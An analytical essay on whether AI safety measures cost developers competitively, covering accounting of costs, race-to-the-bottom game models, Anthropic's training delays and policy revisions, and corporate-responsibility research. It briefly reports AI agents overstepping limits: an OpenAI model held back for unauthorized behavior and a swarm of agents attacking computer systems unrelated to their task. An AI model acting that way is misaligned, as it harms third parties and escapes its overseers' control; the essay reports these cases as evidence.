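# Do safety measures impose a competitive cost on AI developers? The evidence and how to measure it

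## What a competitive cost of safety is

The competitive cost of safety is the profit, market share or capability that an AI developer loses, relative to rivals, by adopting a safety measure. A developer that tests a model for longer before release, or trains it to refuse more requests, may fall behind companies that do neither. It may also gain an advantage if enough customers prefer a careful supplier. Companies need some idea of which effect is larger to decide how much care to take, and governments need it to decide whether to leave that choice to companies.

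A recent example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called the six weeks "substantial" because American developers are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's shares nevertheless closed 15.9% higher that day.

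Anthropic and its rival OpenAI have both acknowledged competitive costs from slowing down, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead, but also that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers. Both statements could be true, but an executive has reasons to make them even if they aren't, because claiming a sacrifice suggests sincerity and claiming a benefit reassures shareholders.

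### Where safety ends and product quality begins

A safety measure is anything a developer does to reduce harm from its models that it would not do just to make the product more useful. Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests, usually qualifies. So do tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring of users, delayed release and limits on use. The definition is hard to apply because developers seldom have a single reason for what they do.

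Training on human feedback is the hardest case to classify. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer, which makes it less abusive and also far more useful. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022), written when Jan Leike led safety research at OpenAI, reported that human evaluators preferred a small version of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model with this training, to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size without it. A company with no interest in safety would do the same training, so a researcher who counts it as a safety measure will find that safety is very profitable. If the researcher excludes it, the remaining measures are mostly restrictions on content, which may carry a competitive cost and which Leike said the comparison did not account for.

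The same problem arises with agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Few businesses want an agent that enters systems without permission, so some of the delay was probably ordinary quality control.

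Security, too, serves both safety and commercial interests. Anthropic wanted part of its six weeks to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could copy to run the model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reported that the company had made its models harder to steal. A theft could put a dangerous tool in a stranger's hands, and it would also give away one of the most valuable things Anthropic owns.

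Safety measures can also work against each other. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of "alignment", the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and argues that progress on one can set back another. A score that adds up everything a company does in the name of safety may therefore include measures that partly cancel each other out.

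Any sensible company would buy some protection for its model weights, so the cleanest solution is to count only what it buys beyond that as a safety measure. This extra protection is hard to measure in practice, because nobody outside the company knows how much it would have bought anyway.

### Adding up the gains and losses

The effect of a safety measure on the developer that adopts it can be written as an accounting identity:

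**net effect = (demand gained + losses avoided) − (direct spending + value of capability lost + value of delay + markets given up)**

Every term is a sum of money over the same period, compared with what would have happened without the measure.

- *Demand gained* is the profit from customers who choose the developer because of the measure.
- *Losses avoided* are the accidents, lawsuits, thefts and fines that the measure prevents, each weighted by its probability.
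- *Direct spending* covers staff, computing power and outside testers.
- *Value of capability lost* is the profit that disappears because the safer model performs worse or refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a fault that researchers call over-refusal.
- *Value of delay* is the profit lost because a model arrives later.
- *Markets given up* are the profits from customers or uses that the developer turns away.

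According to Nolan, Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. The payroll may stay the same, but the company loses whatever those people would have built. An analyst can count that loss as spending or as reduced capability, but not both.

Delay also comes in several forms. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay of release, while ABC News and Lotz described a delay of pre-training. The difference affects the cost, because a company that holds back a finished model gives up sales after paying for the training, whereas a company that has not begun training can use its computers for other work in the meantime. Johnson also quoted Amodei on a third kind, in which Anthropic limited its own employees' use of a new model while it strengthened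 monitoring. Customers don't notice this kind of delay, but it can still slow development, because developers use their models to build the next ones.

### One developer alone, or all of them

Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally good models and each earns $500 million a year. A is considering a package of measures that includes extra testing, a stricter filter and a short delay. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

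| | A adopts alone | Both adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Demand gained | +30 | 0 |
| Losses avoided | +20 | +20 |
| Direct spending | −40 | −40 |
| Value of capability lost | −50 | −10 |
| Value of delay | −60 | −15 |
| Markets given up | −10 | −10 |
| **Net effect on A** | **−110** | **−55** |
| A's profit | 390 | 445 |
| B's profit | 565 | 445 |
| **A's profit minus B's** | **−175** | **0** |

When A acts alone, most of what it loses goes to B. Of the 50 that A loses through a weaker model, 40 goes to B and 10 is lost to both because some customers buy less. Of the 60 that A loses through delay, 45 goes to B. B also gains the 10 from the markets that A gave up, but loses 30 to A from customers who want the safer product. Overall, B gains 65 and A loses 110, so A's position relative to B worsens by 175.

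When both developers adopt the package, each is still 55 poorer, but neither falls behind the other, so the competitive cost is zero. Leike argued similarly in 2022 that without enforced common standards, companies in a competitive market cannot sustain a large loss from alignment work, and that even a company with no competitors has some reason to avoid one.

The "both adopt" condition is hard to meet, though. If Amodei is right about how close the Chinese models are, a rule that binds only American companies would put them in the right-hand column against each other but in the left-hand column against their Chinese rivals. The identity also allows for a company to gain by acting alone. If the package had brought A 150 of new demand instead of 30, A would have come out 10 ahead.

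### Whose cost, and the cost of how much safety

A's loss of 110 is a private cost, meaning a cost to the company. Leaving aside what customers gain or lose, the social cost, meaning the cost to everyone together, is only 45, because 65 of the 110 becomes profit for B. Suppose the package also spares the public $200 million of expected harm that A would never have had to pay for. Society is then 155 better off, while A is still 110 worse off. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) bases an economic model on this gap, in which developers who do not bear the full risk of their systems may move money from safety to performance. Courts and insurers can narrow the gap by making the company pay for the harm, which then enters the identity under losses avoided.

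Average cost and marginal cost can differ widely. Suppose a filter blocks 90 of every 100 kinds of dangerous request for $9 million, and blocking nine more costs another $36 million, mainly because the stricter filter starts to turn away chemistry students. The average cost is then about $450,000 for each kind of request blocked, while the marginal cost, the cost of blocking one more kind, has reached $4 million. A company can truthfully report that its safety work has been cheap so far and still face a high cost for the next step. The next step may also cost less than earlier ones if the developer has already paid for the staff and software it needs.

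Jensen and colleagues used "safety tax" to mean the marginal cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent one that is not. They said this cost could be zero or negative where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars. But they made an exception for companies that let their cars drive themselves on city streets as well as on highways, which would have to pay more for the same level of safety.

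The estimated cost of a safety measure also depends on the period the estimate covers. A developer bears the cost of a delay within months, while the savings from an avoided accident may take years to appear, if anyone can identify them. Some costs fall with practice. Leike recalled that alignment training took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and that by late 2022 the company could do it within three, because it could reuse data and code. But Leike also expected those techniques to fail on more capable models, so the saving may not last.

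Rivals may also copy the measure. Amodei writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made the difference, and that those companies then take more interest in it. If imitation is as common as he believes, the first developer to adopt a measure moves over time from the left-hand column of the table to the right. Its competitive disadvantage shrinks, along with the extra demand it gained by being first.

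### The comparison that nobody can observe

Every term in the identity depends on a counterfactual, or what would have happened to the same developer without the safety measure. Anthropic, for example, either starts training in November or doesn't, so researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes. They have to estimate the other from a comparison, such as the same company a year earlier or a similar company that took less care. The accuracy of the estimate is limited by how closely the comparison matches the counterfactual.

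User numbers can be a misleading measure of the competitive cost of safety. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with tighter restrictions than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and the competitors found more users. The restrictions may have driven users away, but Leike, who offered the example, warned that this was "only correlation", since the products differed in several other ways. Stable Diffusion, for example, was free to download.

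The jump in Anthropic's share price is also hard to interpret. The company had been publicly traded for less than two weeks. Nolan reported that rumors had spread over the weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts doubted. Some investors may have bought because of the rumors, and others may have taken the delay as a hint that the next model was unusually powerful. We can't attribute the 15.9% rise to the delay without knowing where the shares would have closed if Amodei had published nothing.

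### The alignment tax

AI researchers call part of this cost the alignment tax, or safety tax. It is the performance, time or money lost by making a model safer, compared with the same model without that work. *Alignment tax*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, lists a 2017 article on the idea by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, titled *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano organized a 2019 conference talk around the tax, and the slides appear in his *AI alignment landscape*. He suggested that society could get better at paying the tax, for example through agreements between developers, or that researchers could reduce it by finding safe methods that perform about as well as unsafe ones.

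Leike divided the tax in 2022 into a performance tax (the aligned model does worse at something), a development tax (staff, computing power and payments to human raters) and a time-to-deployment tax. Leike proposed measuring lost performance by how much extra computing power the aligned model needs to regain it. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, Leike put the tax at 40%. A reader of Leike's post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that it should be 30%, since the model would use 130% of the original computation.

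Most researchers use a cruder measure, the difference between a model's test scores before and after alignment training. In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) found no mathematical definition of the tax in the literature and proposed one. The definition treats safety and each ability as directions in the space of a model's internal states. The tax rate is 0 when the safety direction is at right angles to all the ability directions, so that a developer can add safety without affecting the abilities. It is 1 when the safety direction is entirely a combination of the ability directions. Young also allowed for a negative tax, where improving an ability also makes the model safer.

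Leike's three taxes match three terms of the identity: capability lost, direct spending and delay. They leave out markets given up and both gains. The alignment tax also compares a model with an unaligned version of itself, while a competitive cost compares a company with its rivals. A developer with a large alignment tax can therefore have no competitive cost, as when both developers adopt the measure in the example above. Turning away a large customer on principle can create a large competitive cost with almost no alignment tax.

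### An older version of the question

Since the 1970s, economists and management scholars have studied whether corporate social responsibility (CSR) raises or lowers the financial performance of ordinary companies. CSR is what a company does for workers, the public or the environment beyond what the law requires, and financial performance means accounting profit, share returns or market value. As with AI safety, the company takes on a cost whose benefits go partly to other people, some customers may reward it, and nobody can observe how the company would have performed without that cost. The studies have disagreed for decades. One reason is that profitable companies can afford more CSR, so profit may lead to CSR rather than result from it. The sizes of the effects probably do not carry over to AI, where a handful of developers compete over months rather than thousands of firms over decades,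 but the reasons for the disagreement are still useful because research on AI developers can make the same mistakes.

People hold three main views on whether safety measures put an AI developer at a competitive disadvantage. Some believe they do, because resources spent on safety can't be spent on performance. Others believe safety measures make up for this by earning customers' trust and preventing disasters. A third group doubts both claims, arguing that careful and careless companies differ in too many other ways for comparing them to settle the question.

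## The view that safety measures put a developer behind

On this view, safety measures put a developer behind because chips and researchers are scarce. Chips used to test one model for dangerous abilities can't train the next one at the same time, and the researchers running the tests can't work on it either. Most of the benefit goes to outsiders, who avoid an accident without paying for the tests. If the first developer to reach a new level of capability also wins most of the customers, a rival that skips the tests may get there first and keep those customers permanently.

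Developers make this argument about themselves. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it warned that if one company paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). In June the company wrote that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (Quartz, 2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to countries in 2024, warning that a few months' lag behind a rival could become permanent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites his warning but disputes this picture of the race.

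### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of the argument, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A team receives 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival does. The number *e*, for enmity, is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

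In the simplest version nobody knows how capable any team is. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to a rival. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of a disaster. It stops cutting when the gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the loss, ε/*n*, which gives

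**s = μ / (e × n)**

or full safety if the right-hand side is 1 or more. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

For two developers, A and B, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5 when μ and *e* both equal 1. The table follows from the same rules.

| A's safety | B's safety | A's chance of winning | A's payoff | B's payoff | Chance of disaster |
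|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 68% | 0.54 | 0.32 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 32% | 0.22 | 0.34 | 44% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.13 | 0.44 | 44% |

If teams A and B both start at full safety, A gains by cutting to 0.8. B has the same incentive, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where each team's payoff is half what it was at full safety. A can't recover that loss by raising its safety alone. Raising it to 0.7 lowers A's payoff by about a tenth and increases B's by more than a third. Returning to full safety halves A's payoff and makes a disaster no less likely than 0.7 does, because B, still at 0.5, then wins seven times out of eight. With five teams instead of two, equilibrium safety falls to 0.2.

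When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level in equilibrium is the size of its lead divided by *e*. When *e* is 1, a developer that is 0.3 ahead therefore has a safety level of 0.3. This fits the common worry that developers only a few months apart have little room for caution. Armstrong and colleagues also concluded that disaster is more likely when teams know each other's capabilities than when they don't. Jensen and colleagues cite a later model with nearly the opposite result, in which revealing capabilities usually reduces the risk.

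### Dividing a budget between safety and performance

Armstrong and colleagues treated safety as an amount that a team subtracts from its score. In 2021 Robert Trager and co-authors described a trade-off between safety and performance. In *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a developer has to divide its resources between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster.

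Jensen, Trager and colleagues built this trade-off into their 2023 model of computing prices. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance, and its chance of winning equals its share of the developers' total performance. The safety tax enters through θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance rises. α and β measure how quickly safety and performance, respectively, grow with the computing power spent on each.

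The main result is that more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 2, the odds that it avoids causing a disaster fall by 29%. If θ is 0.5, they rise by 19%. In the model, a developer can also be very safe if its computing power is so cheap that its rivals can hardly compete.

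In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied how the number of competitors affects the way firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The study assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that unsafe AGI might cause a catastrophe. In their model, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

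But supporters of this view seldom mention that in the Chicago model, if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. So a firm can sometimes gain by being careful first, as long as its rivals believe it will stay careful.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put numbers on how far rivals would follow. In this model several labs share the risk of a catastrophe while competing for a commercial prize, and an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of the prize. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers the accumulated hazard, a running total of the risk of catastrophe, by at least

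**N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the effect of a one-month head start on a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. Labs deciding together would accept the delay for 0.25%, because a delay that they all share doesn't change who wins. If one lab cuts research almost to nothing, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three had made the cut.

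### Whether a shared danger would slow everyone down

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a disaster that would ruin every developer won't restrain them in a race with a large prize for the winner and little for anyone else. Each developer suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, so the harm counts equally against waiting and deploying and doesn't affect the choice between them. A larger catastrophe therefore deters no more than a smaller one. Legal liability can still deter, because it falls on the developer that deploys the unsafe system.

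In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a different result by letting two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. A firm that pauses in their model can count on its rival's own interest in avoiding disaster. In their main analysis, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, both racing and restraint are equilibria when it is intermediate, and restraint is the only equilibrium when it is high. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. At intermediate risk, a developer that slows down may lose its lead, or its rival may slow down too, depending on what each expects of the other.

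Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built, because one firm can gain a large lead before its rival reacts. This is a serious problem in AI because companies use new models internally before releasing them.

### The models assume the trade-off

The main objection to this view is that the modellers assumed from the start that safety puts a developer behind. Armstrong and colleagues subtracted safety from the score, so in their model a careful team can only do worse in the race. They didn't measure how much worse. In the model, that depends on μ, which sets how much capability counts relative to corner-cutting. With μ at 1, a developer that is 0.2 safer than its one rival has a 32% chance of winning. With μ at 10, its chance is 48%. Both developers choose full safety once μ reaches 2, and nobody knows its value for real AI companies.

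Gan acknowledges the same problem, writing that the model's baseline numbers "describe a scenario" and are not estimates. Gan assumed that the labs would use half their computing power for research and set κ to produce that share. Halving κ lowers the share to 8%, and doubling it raises the share to 95%, the most that the model allows. Even with Gan's own κ, a lab that arrives six weeks after two equal rivals has about a 31% chance of the prize instead of 33%. Two percentage points of a huge prize may be worth a lot of money, but that loss is far smaller than the permanent defeat that Aschenbrenner described.

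The models also leave out customers who want safe products. Gan excluded sales from the labs' payoffs to isolate the incentive to go faster, and in the other models safety never attracts customers. The demand gained in the accounting identity for a safety measure is therefore zero by assumption. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the Armstrong model, objected that teams may need some safety to build something that works in the real world.

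Jensen and colleagues have an answer to part of this. They did not fix the value of θ, and a zero or negative value means there is no trade-off, as in their example of self-driving cars. Many experiments have also found that performance rises with computing power in the way they assumed, though they acknowledged that there is far less research on how safety scales.

Gan replies that the labs' speed itself needs explaining. Impatience and the shared risk account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 percentage points in the threshold, so if labs do race that hard, competition for the prize must account for the rest. The 8.3 figure depends on a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and falls to 1.7 if the chance is 25%.

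So the models are good evidence that a company could rationally cut safety even if it would prefer everyone to be careful. But they are of very little use for estimating how far a particular test, filter or delay puts a developer behind. To estimate that, we need to measure the quantities that the modellers had to assume.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Developers' choices when care and speed conflict are another kind of evidence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out the safeguards that each level of AI capability would require. The company promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organization. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that promise. It also separated what Anthropic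 would do regardless of what other developers did from what it recommended for the whole industry, and introduced public risk reports every three to six months.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who objected to one-sided promises "if competitors are blazing ahead" and a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

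In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) put more weight on other problems. Its tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. As an example, Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND that judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

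This makes the revision weaker evidence of a competitive cost than it first appears. A company may drop a promise because it can't keep it however much it spends, or because it can't tell when the promise applies. Anthropic also states in the announcement that it had introduced the previous level of safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It was worried about the additional cost of the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy.

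The warning that the weakest developers would set the pace is also mostly about public safety. Whether a lone pause protects people is a separate question from how far it sets the company back. Anthropic likewise objected in its June statement that a lone pause would change who led the field without giving the world the wider deliberation it needed.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei warned that commercial incentives could make such risks worse through "a race to the bottom".

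The essay proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step and left the other two to collective action. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

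This is roughly how a company in one of the race models would behave. Evaluators need not slow a developer much, so it can invite them in on its own, whereas a speed limit would put it behind unless its rivals had one too. But Amodei had other reasons to wait. Some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support, and one company slowing down alone would do less for safety.

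Rivals responded warmly. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right", and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the company was considering a slowdown. OpenAI had delayed its Astra model the week before. Fudenberg and Koh also list Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

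Then in November Anthropic slowed down on its own. Besides the six-week delay in training its next model, it announced a trial policy of waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic evidently thought it could survive some delay even if its rivals didn't slow down. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

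### Why fear of a cost is weak evidence of the cost

Executives who say they fear falling behind may be sincere, but they also benefit from saying it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rule that holds every company to the same pace can help the leader stay ahead. Other critics have warned that government intervention would mainly protect established firms. A less cynical explanation, from the Chicago model, is that common rules would relieve firms of the pressure to sacrifice safety. On either account, a company that wants such rules has a reason to stress the disadvantage of acting alone.

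Developers can also use the fear of falling behind as an excuse for inaction. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* observes that Anthropic's June statement offered a pause only if other leading developers verifiably paused too, and that it came three days after the company had filed to go public. A developer making such an offer gives up nothing until the others accept it.

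Sincere fear can also be mistaken. Suppose a developer could delay a release by six weeks without losing any customers, but its managers believe a tenth of them would leave. They release on time, so nobody finds out how many customers would have left, and the belief survives. Rivals who see the release may conclude that they can't delay either. A whole industry could therefore race to avoid a loss that is much smaller than everyone thinks. It could equally be racing because the fear is correct, and the companies' behavior would look the same.

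A company's statements deserve more weight when it faces consequences for being wrong. For example, investors can sue over misleading remarks about delay in a prospectus. Cases where a developer kept a safety measure and outsiders can count the business it then lost or gained, such as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, are better evidence.

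## The view that safety measures pay for themselves

Supporters of this view agree that testing, monitoring and delay cost money, but they expect a careful developer to earn it back. In the accounting identity, demand gained and losses avoided would together be at least as large as all the costs. In the invented example, developer A gained $30 million of new demand when it alone adopted the package of measures, but it would have needed $140 million to break even. The race models can't show whether safety measures pay for themselves, because safety attracts no customers in them. The evidence has to come from real companies, and most of it comes from industries other than AI.

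### Why treating people well might be profitable

A company depends on customers, employees, lenders, suppliers and officials, who can all help or hinder it. Management scholars call these people stakeholders, a term the philosopher R. Edward Freeman popularized in a 1984 book on business strategy. Instrumental stakeholder theory is the claim that a company makes more money if it treats its stakeholders well. The theory does not address whether the company also has a duty to treat them well.

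In 1995 the management scholar Thomas Jones gave the theory an argument based on trust. No contract covers everything that can go wrong, so companies spend a good deal on checking on each other. People who trust a company can skip some of those checks and offer it better terms. Jones also thought that trustworthiness is hard to fake for long, so companies that would keep their word even when breaking it was profitable have the most to gain.

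A bank that buys an AI model, for example, can't easily confirm that the developer tested it thoroughly or deletes the bank's documents when it says it will. If the bank would otherwise spend $100,000 on its own checks, a developer it trusts can charge up to $100,000 more than one it doesn't.

### Customers, staff, accidents and regulators

*Strategic CSR* (Vishwanathan, van Oosterhout and colleagues, 2020) reviewed decades of research on how corporate social responsibility might raise profits. Some of it concerns customers, who can seldom judge how carefully a company works and so rely on its reputation. Researchers have found that people are more satisfied with products from responsible companies, more inclined to buy them and more willing to pay extra, although an intention to buy is weaker evidence than a sale.

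Reputation also depends on what outsiders can see. A published test report may win customers for an AI developer, but strict monitoring of its own employees probably won't, even if the monitoring prevents more harm. A company can therefore gain from looking careful without changing much, and Vishwanathan and colleagues cite critics who accuse firms of using CSR this way.

Responsible companies also find it easier to hire. Turban and Greening reported in 1997 that a strong rating for corporate social responsibility made a company more attractive to job seekers, and later researchers found that employees who benefit from fair pay and safer conditions are more committed to their employer. The effect could be larger in AI, because few people know how to train the most advanced models, and any who join one developer because of its safety policy are unavailable to its rivals.

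Lenders and shareholders may offer better terms too, partly because responsible companies tend to disclose more. AI developers need so much capital that even a slightly lower rate would be valuable. A developer that borrows $100 billion saves $100 million a year if lenders charge it a tenth of a percentage point less.

Care can also prevent accidents, directly or by alerting managers to problems earlier. Vishwanathan and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's emissions scandal, which they blame partly on a culture in which employees were afraid to pass bad news upwards. They point out that lower risk preserves profit rather than generating it. The benefit is therefore easy to overlook, since a company's accounts don't show the lawsuits it avoided.

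Finally, the review cites research linking public support for a company to more favorable regulation and enforcement, and to more government purchases. An AI developer that already publishes its test results would also have less to change if a law required this. But a government can object to a supplier's limits on use, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

### Constraints that prompt invention

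The most ambitious argument on this side is the Porter hypothesis. In 1991 Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard Business School, proposed that strict environmental rules could make companies more competitive. He and Claas van der Linde developed the idea in 1995, arguing that pollution is often wasted material or energy that the company has paid for. They argued that a rule against pollution makes managers look for waste they had overlooked, and the savings may exceed the cost of complying.

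Economists separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. The weak version is that well-designed rules lead companies to innovate more. The strong version is that companies gain enough from this innovation to be better off financially than they would have been without the rules. The weak version can be true even if the rules reduce companies' profits, for instance if engineers who work on cleaner production would otherwise have designed a better product.

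The weak version has better support. Jaffe and Palmer found in 1997 that US industries spent more on research after their costs of complying with environmental rules rose, but found little evidence that these industries obtained more patents. In 2011, Lanoie and colleagues published a study of about 4,200 factories in seven rich countries. Stricter policy was associated with more environmental research, and that research with better business results, but the gain was too small to offset the policy's direct cost.

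The standard objection is that a company shouldn't need a rule to make it do something profitable. Porter and van der Linde replied that managers have limited time and information, so they miss opportunities. Their explanation is more plausible for a century-old chemical plant than for an AI developer whose researchers look for efficiency gains every day. But AI is so new that many profitable methods must still be undiscovered, and safety researchers may find some of them.

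At least one piece of safety research has paid for itself. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind presented a method of training on human feedback, largely as a way to get AI systems to do what people want when the goal is hard to write down. The same approach later made language models far more useful, as the comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3 showed. But this is only one example, chosen because it succeeded, and the method spread to OpenAI's competitors, who got much of the benefit without paying for the early research.

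Porter's argument concerns rules that bind every company in a country, whereas most AI safety measures have been voluntary. Under a strict national rule, a company's domestic rivals face the same requirements while it looks for savings, and the company gains a head start if other countries adopt the rule later. A developer that adopts safety measures voluntarily could be at a disadvantage to domestic rivals that don't.

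### Four attempts to pool the evidence

Researchers have published many meta-analyses of studies on CSR and profit. *Environmental, social and governance (ESG) activity and firm performance*, a review of these meta-analyses, started with 69 candidates published between 1980 and early 2019. Four of the best-known meta-analyses, published between 2003 and 2023, all found a positive link.

*Corporate social and financial performance* (Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes, 2003), which combined studies published between 1972 and 1997, is the earliest of the four and the most favorable. It won a prize that promotes socially responsible investing, and the announcement, *Moskowitz Prize Study Removes Doubt Over Link*, summed it up with the claim that CSR "does not cost, it pays". *Does it pay to be good and does it matter* (Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh, 2009) found a weaker link between social and financial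 performance in a larger set of studies, and a weaker one still in the 106 studies from the latest decade.

Vishwanathan and colleagues then collected 296 published articles and 48 working papers. *CSR and firm profitability* (Hirsch, Petersen and colleagues, 2023) covered the most studies and confirmed a small positive link, but also found that journals favored statistically significant results.

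| | Studies pooled | Average correlation between CSR and financial performance |
|---|---|---|
| Orlitzky and colleagues | 52 (33,878 observations) | 0.18 as measured, 0.36 after correction |
| Margolis and colleagues | 251 | 0.13 (median 0.09, weighted average 0.11) |
| Vishwanathan and colleagues | 344 (402,863 observations) | 0.07, or 0.03 with other factors held constant |
| Hirsch and colleagues | 512 (7,800 results) | small and positive |

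The two figures for the 2003 study differ because one is corrected for measurement error. If two rating agencies disagree about how responsible a company is, at least one of them is wrong, and such errors make any real link with profit look weaker than it is. The correction estimates how strong the link would be with perfect measurements. In a summary with the same title as the study, Kurtz (2008) gives the corrected figure and reports that as many as 1,000 unpublished studies without a positive result would be needed to change the conclusion.

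The link was weaker in later work, partly because less of the data came from companies rating themselves. Self-ratings produce higher correlations, averaging 0.13 in the data of Vishwanathan and colleagues, against 0.05 for ratings by outsiders. About 35% of the 2003 data was self-reported, compared with 9% of theirs. The link also seems to have faded over time. Even with objective measures, the correlation was 0.14 in studies published before 1998 and 0.03 in later ones. Vishwanathan and colleagues suggest that CSR stopped setting companies apart once many had adopted it.

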